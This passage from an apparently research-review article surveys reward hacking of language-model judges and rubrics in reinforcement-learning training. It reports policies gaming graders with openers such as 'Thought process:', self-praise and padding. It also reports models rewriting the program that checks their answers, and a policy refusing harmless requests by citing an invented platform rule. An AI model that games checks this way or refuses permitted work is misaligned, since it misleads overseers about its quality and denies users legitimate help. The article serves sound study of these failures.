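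Qwen3.6-35B-A3B differed in that "{" was the only string it usually accepted. It accepted the next most successful string, "Thought process:", on only 3.2% of problems. Even if the policy produced "Thought process:" 4.4% of the time, its exposure under this judge would be about 0.4. Blocking "{" alone would probably have been enough against these 14 patterns, although Lyu and colleagues did not try it. They ran this judge once with "{" planted at the lowest dose, and the policy exploited nothing.

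A judge that rejects all the patterns is safer still. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against a larger xVerify model, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

If a judge has many weaknesses, adding rules one at a time may never fix them all. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, added a written patch after each exploit of a simulated regulation, but later strategies often satisfied the patch's wording while keeping the exploit.

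### Loopholes nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues' results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A larger policy might find tricks outside the 14 patterns, and open-ended tasks probably offer many more such tricks. Because the researchers planted the patterns, the results also don't show how a policy would start producing them on its own.

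A policy can find a loophole through its training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the solution. A model could rewrite that program so that its solution always passed. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat.

They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All had passed the check, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. In the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated. In another test, with three small models and a fixed number of examples, cheating began later when 5% of the examples contained it than when 10% or 20% did.

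The type of cheating also depended on the starting point. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost entirely by rewriting the checking program. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number instead.

Some policies have found loopholes that researchers did not plant. Zhao and colleagues were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge when the policy collapsed into openers such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", with fewer than 30 tokens per response. They later tested the same judge with a prompt telling it to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 67% of questions in one general test set.

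*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a subtler case. Fifteen of its 16 training runs looked normal. In the other, GPT-4o graded answers to factual questions, using a long prompt with worked examples and detailed rules for edge cases. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps, and then the score rose sharply. On 150 questions from a separate test, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the final policy's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.

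The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers in a more structured style without changing their content, the share that GPT-4o marked as correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Chat models use this kind of formatting all the time, so even a modest bias in its favour can affect many scores.

Su replaced the long prompt with a five-line one, under which the judge checks only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and has not seen the exploit since. This is weak evidence for short prompts, because only one run in 16 had gone wrong with the old prompt and Su removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts at the same time.

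This exploit, like the one Huang and colleagues saw, appeared only after 400 or more training steps, so a run with no exploit in its first 300 steps may still develop one later.

### Planting the flaw in the judge

In their bonus experiments, Wang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They left the policy, Qwen3-4B, as it was and planted the flaw in a rubric judge. Their environment, CHERRL, which they also used to test an agent that detects hacking from training logs, has two judges. One grades the response against the rubric, and the other checks for the feature that earns the bonus:

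reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the reward keeps rising although the rubric score has stalled or dropped.

The four features were favoured words, a warm closing tone, praise of the response itself and a fixed three-part format. The researchers tried each on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench.

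In the six settings where hacking occurred, Wang and colleagues link its onset to whether the feature accompanied good answers early in training. They measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer shows the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
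|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, onset came later when the ratio was lower. This is consistent with GRPO, in which a feature that accompanies good answers gets some of its advantage from the rubric score. Self-praise tended to appear in poor answers, so the bonus first had to offset a lower rubric score.

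However, six runs is a small sample, and the ratio is unstable. For the three-part format, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy produces the feature.

The researchers also varied the size of the bonus. Cutting it from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the onset from step 70 to step 133 for the favoured words on HealthBench, and from step 262 to step 316 for the three-part format. An exclusion rule that removes most but not all of the undeserved credit might likewise only postpone the problem.

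Once exploitation began, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the favoured words every time, the warm tone and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, and the three-part format in only 66%. In training, the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. The favoured words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

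Self-praise was the last feature the policy learned to exploit on both tasks, yet it did the most damage on both. Training on HealthBench without any bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for a warm tone, the policy ended at 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise, it ended at 36.1, well below its starting score.

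## Do judges apply the rules they are given?

Tricks such as "Thought process:" can fool a judge completely. On open-ended tasks, a judge more often errs by giving too much credit to an answer that looks reasonable. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of this false credit a policy collects in training. They trained the same policy against a weak judge and a strong one, and used their reference panel to check the credit.

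### A weak judge and a strong one

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI, and changed nothing else.

The researchers picked these judges from seven candidates. They had each candidate grade responses by the untrained policy and compared its verdicts with the majority vote of the reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The table shows results for the two they chose and the worst of the others, as percentages of all verdicts.

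| Judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepts 10.3% of criteria, but by a rough estimate, more than a third of the credits it gives are false. This is because the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria. If 25 criteria in 100 deserve credit, GPT-4o-mini misses about 7 of them and wrongly credits about 10 others, so about 10 of its roughly 28 credits are false. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B is a little under a fifth.

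GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still train with cheap judges.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked false credit through training by having the policy answer the same 300 test questions every 25 steps. At each checkpoint, they looked only at criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

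If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects some of those with a combined weight of 9, the exploitation rate is 45%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts does not count as false credit.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

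Late in the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. Its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

The 65% applies only to the newest credits, not the whole reward. Some of these credits are new only because the policy mentioned a point it had left out at the previous checkpoint. Once a policy runs out of real improvements, errors also make up a larger share of the new credits, even if it has found no new weakness in the judge. The fall in the panel's score is therefore the clearer sign that something went wrong.

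Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini judging medical answers, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but GPT-4o-mini ended up giving all three sizes roughly the same reward.

HealthBench provided a check independent of the panel, because GPT-4.1 graded those answers against physicians' rubrics. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (a quarter according to the paper's text, but 19% by its own figures). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Even with the weak judge, the policy ended better than it started, so much of the later training was wasted but did not erase the gain. The strong judge did not guarantee better answers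 either, because the rubrics left out much of what makes a response good.

### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate is accurate only if the panel's verdicts are right. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. They used macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, scored here out of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

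GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1, so by the experts' standard it was about as good as the panel models that checked it. Some of its 15–28% error rate may therefore reflect the panel's strictness rather than the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a credit counts as an error only when every panel member rejects it. The rates are a lower bound only if those unanimous rejections are correct.

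There is some reason to think the panel's unanimous rejections are usually correct. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 criteria with human labels. Three of the best judges were GPT-5.4 and two models closely related to the other panel members. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for records of coding work. When three judges with such different errors all reject a criterion, a shared mistake is less likely, though still possible.

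Of the two judges used in training, GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B on the experts' labels, but it gave about seven times as much false credit during training.

### Where the false credit came from

For each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below illustrate these types using the case of the baby with a fever.

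| Type of error | Share | Example criterion | Response that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partly met criteria** | **36.0%** | | |
| Missing part | 32.9% | Urges a same-day examination and warns against aspirin | Urges the examination but never mentions aspirin |
| Incomplete list | 3.1% | Describes at least three warning signs | Describes two |
| **Implied content treated as stated** | **34.6%** | | |
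| Inferred claim | 17.9% | States that young babies can become seriously ill quickly | Only tells the parent to go to hospital tonight |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Urges a same-day examination and explains why | Gives no reason |
| **Imprecise matching** | **29.4%** | | |
| Related concept | 8.3% | Gives the fever threshold for a rectal reading | Gives the threshold for an armpit reading |
| Right topic only | 21.1% | States the paracetamol dose for the baby's weight | Says that the dose depends on weight |

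The most common error, at 32.9% of false credit, was giving credit when part of a criterion was missing, which the prompt's compound rule plainly forbids. The true share is arguably higher, since a recommendation without its required reason also misses part of a criterion. With incomplete lists and missing support, the total is 52.6%, so about half of the false credit broke a rule already in the prompt.

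The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.4 was told to name the "structural requirement" that the judge had failed to enforce, which may have made it more likely to cite missing parts. It was also one of the three panel members whose rejections it was explaining.

The mix of errors barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges and both subjects. In the mathematics runs, by contrast, policies settled on one trick. Here the policy seems to have learned to write more of what the judge already credited too easily. A response that touches on many relevant points without finishing any of them would score well under all six types of error.

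### Does the compound rule do anything?

Mahmoud and colleagues counted the errors the judge made with the rule, but they never ran the same judge without it. The rule may therefore have prevented errors that their results don't measure.

An experiment in *Are We Grading Properly?* suggests that the rule does have an effect. Dixit and Hosseini split criteria that required "all of the following" into separate items and had the same judge regrade the same responses with HealthBench's prompt. Scores on the affected conversations rose by 18.9 percentage points, so the judge had evidently been refusing credit for many partly met criteria. If it had been ignoring the rule and giving full credit for any one part, the split would have lowered scores, because each part now earned only its own share. The judges were 2026 models, though, so the result may not hold for GPT-4o-mini, which is considerably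 older.

Other tests show judges applying a rule correctly in easy cases but breaking it in harder ones. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave six open models the results of two responses on five yes-or-no criteria. Under the rule, a response could win only if it did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The judges handled every clear win and every tie correctly. When each response was better on at least one criterion, neither could win, but the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. In 577 of these cases, the judge picked the same response when the order changed. It was always the response that met more criteria, although the rule explicitly banned choosing a winner that way.

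A judge's scoring habits can also override the written definitions in a scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels without changing what the levels meant. Scores shifted by more than chance could explain, and every judge tested was affected to some degree. GPT-4o-mini had the largest shift of any judge on three of the benchmarks.

### Would stricter wording help?

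Peng and colleagues found the same leniency in much stronger judges. Their standard prompt for research reports required a "no" if the response only partially addressed a criterion, but accepting partial answers was still one of the frontier models' two main errors. The other was inventing requirements that were not in the criterion.

They then tried a stricter version that allowed a "yes" only if the response covered the criterion explicitly and completely, and required a "no" for anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. This comes close to an exclusion rule against the first two groups of errors in the table above. They tested it on six judges, using a fifth of their data. The table below shows the change in *balanced accuracy*, which averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria.

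| Judge | Research reports | Coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 |

The strict wording helped the two weakest judges a great deal on coding work and hurt several of the others. It helped GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, on one task and hurt it on the other. One likely reason is that a model can be lenient in one field and harsh in another, so no single sentence about strictness can correct both. GPT-5.4, for instance, often accepted near-matches in research reports but treated optional steps as compulsory in coding work.

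Balanced accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a judge used in training. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that a wrong rejection can slow learning, but a wrong acceptance can teach the policy to produce responses that fail the rubric. A stricter prompt that prevents some wrong acceptances but causes a slightly larger number of wrong rejections could lower a judge's accuracy and still improve training. Peng and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results can't show whether this happens.

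### Would splitting criteria help?

*Rubricon* recommends splitting compound criteria instead. In principle, this should reduce false credit in two ways. Suppose a response meets only one part of a two-part criterion worth six points, and a lenient judge gives it six points instead of none. If each part is a separate criterion worth three points, the response earns three points fairly, and the judge can add at most three more by mistake. The judge also has to consider the missing part by itself, so the response can't get credit for that part just because it met the other one.

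The argument for splitting compound questions is stronger than the evidence that it improves verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that judges facing a compound question often focus on its most noticeable part. Its developers divided the correctness of coding work into three simpler questions, which together reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each alone. This result doesn't show whether the three questions are more accurate than the original compound question. Malaquias et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, cite a method that repeatedly splits coarse criteria and say that it made judges more accurate and reward models more stable.

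*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), however, found that separate criteria did not consistently improve judges' agreement with humans. On an instruction-following task, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.536 with a single overall rubric and 0.167 with separate criteria. The lower correlation may be partly due to how the separate scores were added up. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that splitting and clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other, but not with humans. Testing a new rubric by how well the training judge matches a panel of other models could therefore miss disagreement with humans.

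Splitting also makes rubrics longer, and judges often grade the whole rubric in one call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on HealthBench criteria graded together and one at a time. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria, but only 36% of responses got the same verdict on every criterion. Peng and colleagues saw little harm from grouping criteria for research reports, but for the much longer coding records, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers were short, and grading their criteria one at a time had made little difference, so a split rubric would probably be safe for such answers.

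Some criteria should not be split. Splitting one that asks for "at least one of the following" changes the requirement. Dixit and Hosseini found that doing so lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points, because responses that had fully met the original criterion now earned only partial credit. They also note that the author of an "all of" criterion may want it scored all or nothing.

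Even perfect splitting would address only about half of the false credit that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Peng and colleagues' judges still accepted partial answers after criteria that combined several independent conditions had been removed, because an answer can leave a number or qualifier out of even a single claim. Putting the expected answer in the criterion should help more with inferred claims and loose matching. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" over "Mentions the capital city of Canada", because a judge could accept any remark on the topic as meeting the second criterion.

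### Judges that reason before scoring

GPT-4o-mini had to write an explanation before each verdict, so a short explanation isn't enough to make a judge careful. GPT-OSS-120B is a *reasoning model*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. That might be why it did better, but the two models differ in many other ways.

*RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction-following criteria, found that explicit reasoning made their verdicts more accurate. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed a controlled experiment to test whether reasoning also makes a judge harder to exploit, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

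The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold standard" and had it score responses to ordinary user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, all from the Qwen3 family, to reproduce its scores. They trained some to give a score immediately. They trained others first to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and scores, a step called *distillation*, and then with reinforcement learning. Finally, they used each judge to train policies for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results. The three starting policies had between 4 and 8 billion parameters.

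The table lists some of the judges, with their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed test set, where 100 would be perfect.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | Scores only | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores only | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
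| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Distillation and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Became very high |

Agreement on the test set did not predict the outcome. The distilled 4B judge had the lowest agreement of the five, yet policies trained with it did far better than those trained with the 14B judges. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the collapse. Rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each request improved the judge's test score but did not prevent the collapse either.

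Reasoning alone did not prevent exploitation. The 8B judge that had practised reasoning without copying GPT-OSS-120B's was exploited much like the others. When judges were distilled from shorter reasoning, about 43 tokens on average instead of 982, the policies trained against them showed more severe reward hacking.

### What the policies had learned

Up to this point, the distilled reasoning judges look like a solution. Then Liu and colleagues read the responses.

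The scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. By then, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the distilled 4B judge was refusing harmless requests. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy declined, cited an invented platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the roughly 100 responses the researchers checked.

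GPT-OSS-120B gave the essay refusal a 9. In its reasoning, the judge worked through its instructions but took the policy's invented rule as real. It therefore concluded that refusing was the correct response, and it noted that there was no adversarial content.

Those instructions already told the judge to check whether a response was "adversarially crafted to achieve a high score" and, if so, to treat it as very poor. The researchers had added this exclusion rule, along with markers around the response, after seeing similar tricks in early experiments. Once they knew about the new strategy, they rewrote the prompt to target it specifically and added further rules to the system prompt, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to recognise the strategy.

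The strategy worked on other judges too. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, but the policy scored 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's real wishes, and that policy scored 86% on the harder prompts.

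The high scores in the last column of the table therefore mean that the policies had learned to produce answers that GPT-OSS-120B scores highly, not that they had become better assistants. The small judges were distilled from GPT-OSS-120B and probably acquired some of its weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B.

This is also a warning about the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, which was the same GPT-OSS-120B. Its exploitation rate stayed flat, but their medical run with the 7B policy ended at step 475, well before the step at which Liu and colleagues' policies made their discovery. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different batch sizes and tasks, and Liu and colleagues' judges gave one overall score instead of checking separate criteria. An invented rule against essays would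 do little to convince a judge that a response lists three warning signs, but it might convince one that the response was right to leave them out.

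## What happens when a rubric mostly lists what to include?

Even a judge that applies a rubric well can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in their medical run with the strong judge, where false credit stayed fairly low throughout. They compared the trained policy's responses to 500 prompts with the original model's. The reference panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

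The two verdicts often conflicted on the same prompt. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the original when judging without it on 304 of 432 prompts. The reverse happened on 8.

Without the rubrics, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
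| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. On the factual correctness scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four errors, so the typical response contained perhaps one more error after training than before.

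A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons against the model it started from.

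### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics said too little about what to avoid. They had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met by original (%) | Met by trained (%) |
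|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style and format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Obedience to a ban | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

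The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can supply by adding a stock sentence to every answer.

With these weights, avoiding mistakes hardly affects the score. Improvement on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points out of 100. Even if the policy had failed every absence-based criterion, losing about 4.4 points, its score would still have risen by 9.

The trained policy also met the few criteria that checked for errors slightly more often than the original policy did, although the judges without rubrics rated its answers as less accurate. Either these criteria covered other errors, or the judges with rubrics overlooked mistakes when they had a long list of criteria to mark.

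Over the run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training. Responses that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44), including more false ones (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria a response met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. Meeting absence-based criteria was unrelated to length.

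This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so they can't show that the balance caused the decline.

Their second test does not settle the question either. They gave the same policies questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics are 76.1% presence-based and 22.5% absence-based by weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider consistent with the rubrics being more balanced. But the policies had not trained on those rubrics, and the judges who gave the ratings did not see them. A more likely reason for the small drop is that the responses to these questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

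### Judges without a rubric have preferences too

One objection is that the judges without rubrics may penalize answers just for being long. They had no criteria for the particular question, but they had to rate five general qualities, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall score. Their prompt also included an instruction that a response listing many items and getting several wrong "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate". This is fairly close to how the trained policy's responses differed from the original's.

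All three judges preferred the original. They came from different companies, but they all used this prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues did not ask doctors which answers they preferred.

A later experiment shows how much the choice of judge can matter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with rubrics in four fields. Two judges then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

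| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely about the same answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the completeness worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. Using only one judge without a rubric could therefore have produced a result for or against the trained policy.

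In medicine, both judges preferred the original model, and the researchers also had a better standard than the judges' preferences. HealthBench includes a separate set of criteria, written by practising doctors, for whether a response makes the right decision for the user. The researchers kept these out of training, and the policy's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria, which are written for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. In a repeat of the run, most of the fall came within the first 50 steps.

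When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. One criterion requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The judge that applied the doctors' criteria was itself a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a separate test, it agreed with doctors' verdicts nearly as well as the doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the drop was 8 points instead of 28. Scores fell with both judges, so the decline in medicine is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

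### Is the list or the sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. It argues that the cause is the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for a missed decision with easier points elsewhere.

The researchers first tested the reward itself, before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the training judge score them again:

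- Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100.
- Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need changed it by +0.3, because no criterion forbade the test.
- Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning raised it by 1.1, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

This evidence is stronger than the correlations because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Adding material raised scores substantially, and serious mistakes barely lowered them.

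They then trained policies with different versions of the reward. Some versions kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts became a score.

| Reward | Score on doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |
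| Weighted sum plus one general criterion | 34.2 |

Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the loss.

But the last row shows that the contents of the list matter too. That version kept the sum and added one criterion, which requires the response to answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This recovered nearly as much of the lost score as regrouping did. No version came close to the untrained model's score, so neither explanation accounts for the whole decline.

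Rubrics that only list what to include do not always do harm. The writing and medical rubrics both contained only positive criteria, but the trained policy gained 16.0 points on a general measure of appropriateness in writing and lost 28.9 in medicine. It also lost 11.2 points in science, even though the science rubrics included negative weights. The researchers do not know why writing improved, but they suggest that the policy may work new material into a piece of writing instead of appending it.

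### Why exclusions are harder to list

A doctor could list most of what a good answer about the feverish baby should contain, including the same-day examination, the warning signs and perhaps a safe dose of paracetamol. But there is no limit to the mistakes an answer could make. It might recommend aspirin, an ice bath or honey, give the dose for an older child, or put the urgent advice after ten paragraphs about thermometers. Each exclusion rule covers only one of these mistakes, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that an answer can also be misleading or overconfident in ways nobody can list.

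Researchers usually derive rubrics from reference answers, which adds to the difficulty. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, gave a language model a reference answer and asked it for criteria. A reference answer shows what a response should include, but not the mistakes the policy will make.

Exclusions can also be harder to judge. A judge can confirm that a response lists a warning sign by finding one passage, but confirming that it "contains no medically incorrect statements" requires checking every claim and having the medical knowledge to do so correctly.

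One remedy is to look at bad responses before writing the rubric. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), four models of different sizes answer each instruction, and a larger model then lists the ways a response could fail. On FollowBench, a test of following several constraints at once, policies trained on the resulting checklists met every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for policies trained on checklists derived from the instruction alone. The two were level on InFoBench. The method turns possible failures into requirements of every kind, so the result doesn't show that exclusions made the difference.

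### Pitfalls and negative points

Gunjal and colleagues included pitfalls in their rubrics from the start, and these make up 13.1% of the criteria in their medical dataset and 14.5% in their science dataset. One science pitfall gives the judge a specific mistake to look for. In a question about how well boric acid dissolves, the answer must not apply a constant meant for ionic compounds to a covalent acid.

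Other exclusions in effect require a response to include something. For example, one pitfall for a medical question about correcting acidity in the blood penalises a response that recommends the full calculated dose and "does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. A policy can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence about the risks.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained a policy without the pitfall criteria. It scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the same as the policy trained with them. Training with only the criteria marked essential lowered the score to 34.9%, so the benchmark could detect some changes to the rubric.

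They attribute this to the difficulty of writing good pitfalls, which requires foreseeing the policy's most common or most serious mistakes. That may be right, but the test was also poorly suited to detecting a benefit. HealthBench's own rubrics consist mostly of inclusions, so a policy that pads its answers can do well on them. GPT-4o-mini judged the test and had also supplied the training rewards. The result shows that these pitfalls didn't raise the HealthBench score, but not whether they made the answers more accurate or more concise.

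Doctors wrote HealthBench's negative items, and some are very specific. For example, one deducts points if a response lists a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. Such items help explain why absence-based criteria have more than twice as much weight in HealthBench as in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used for training.

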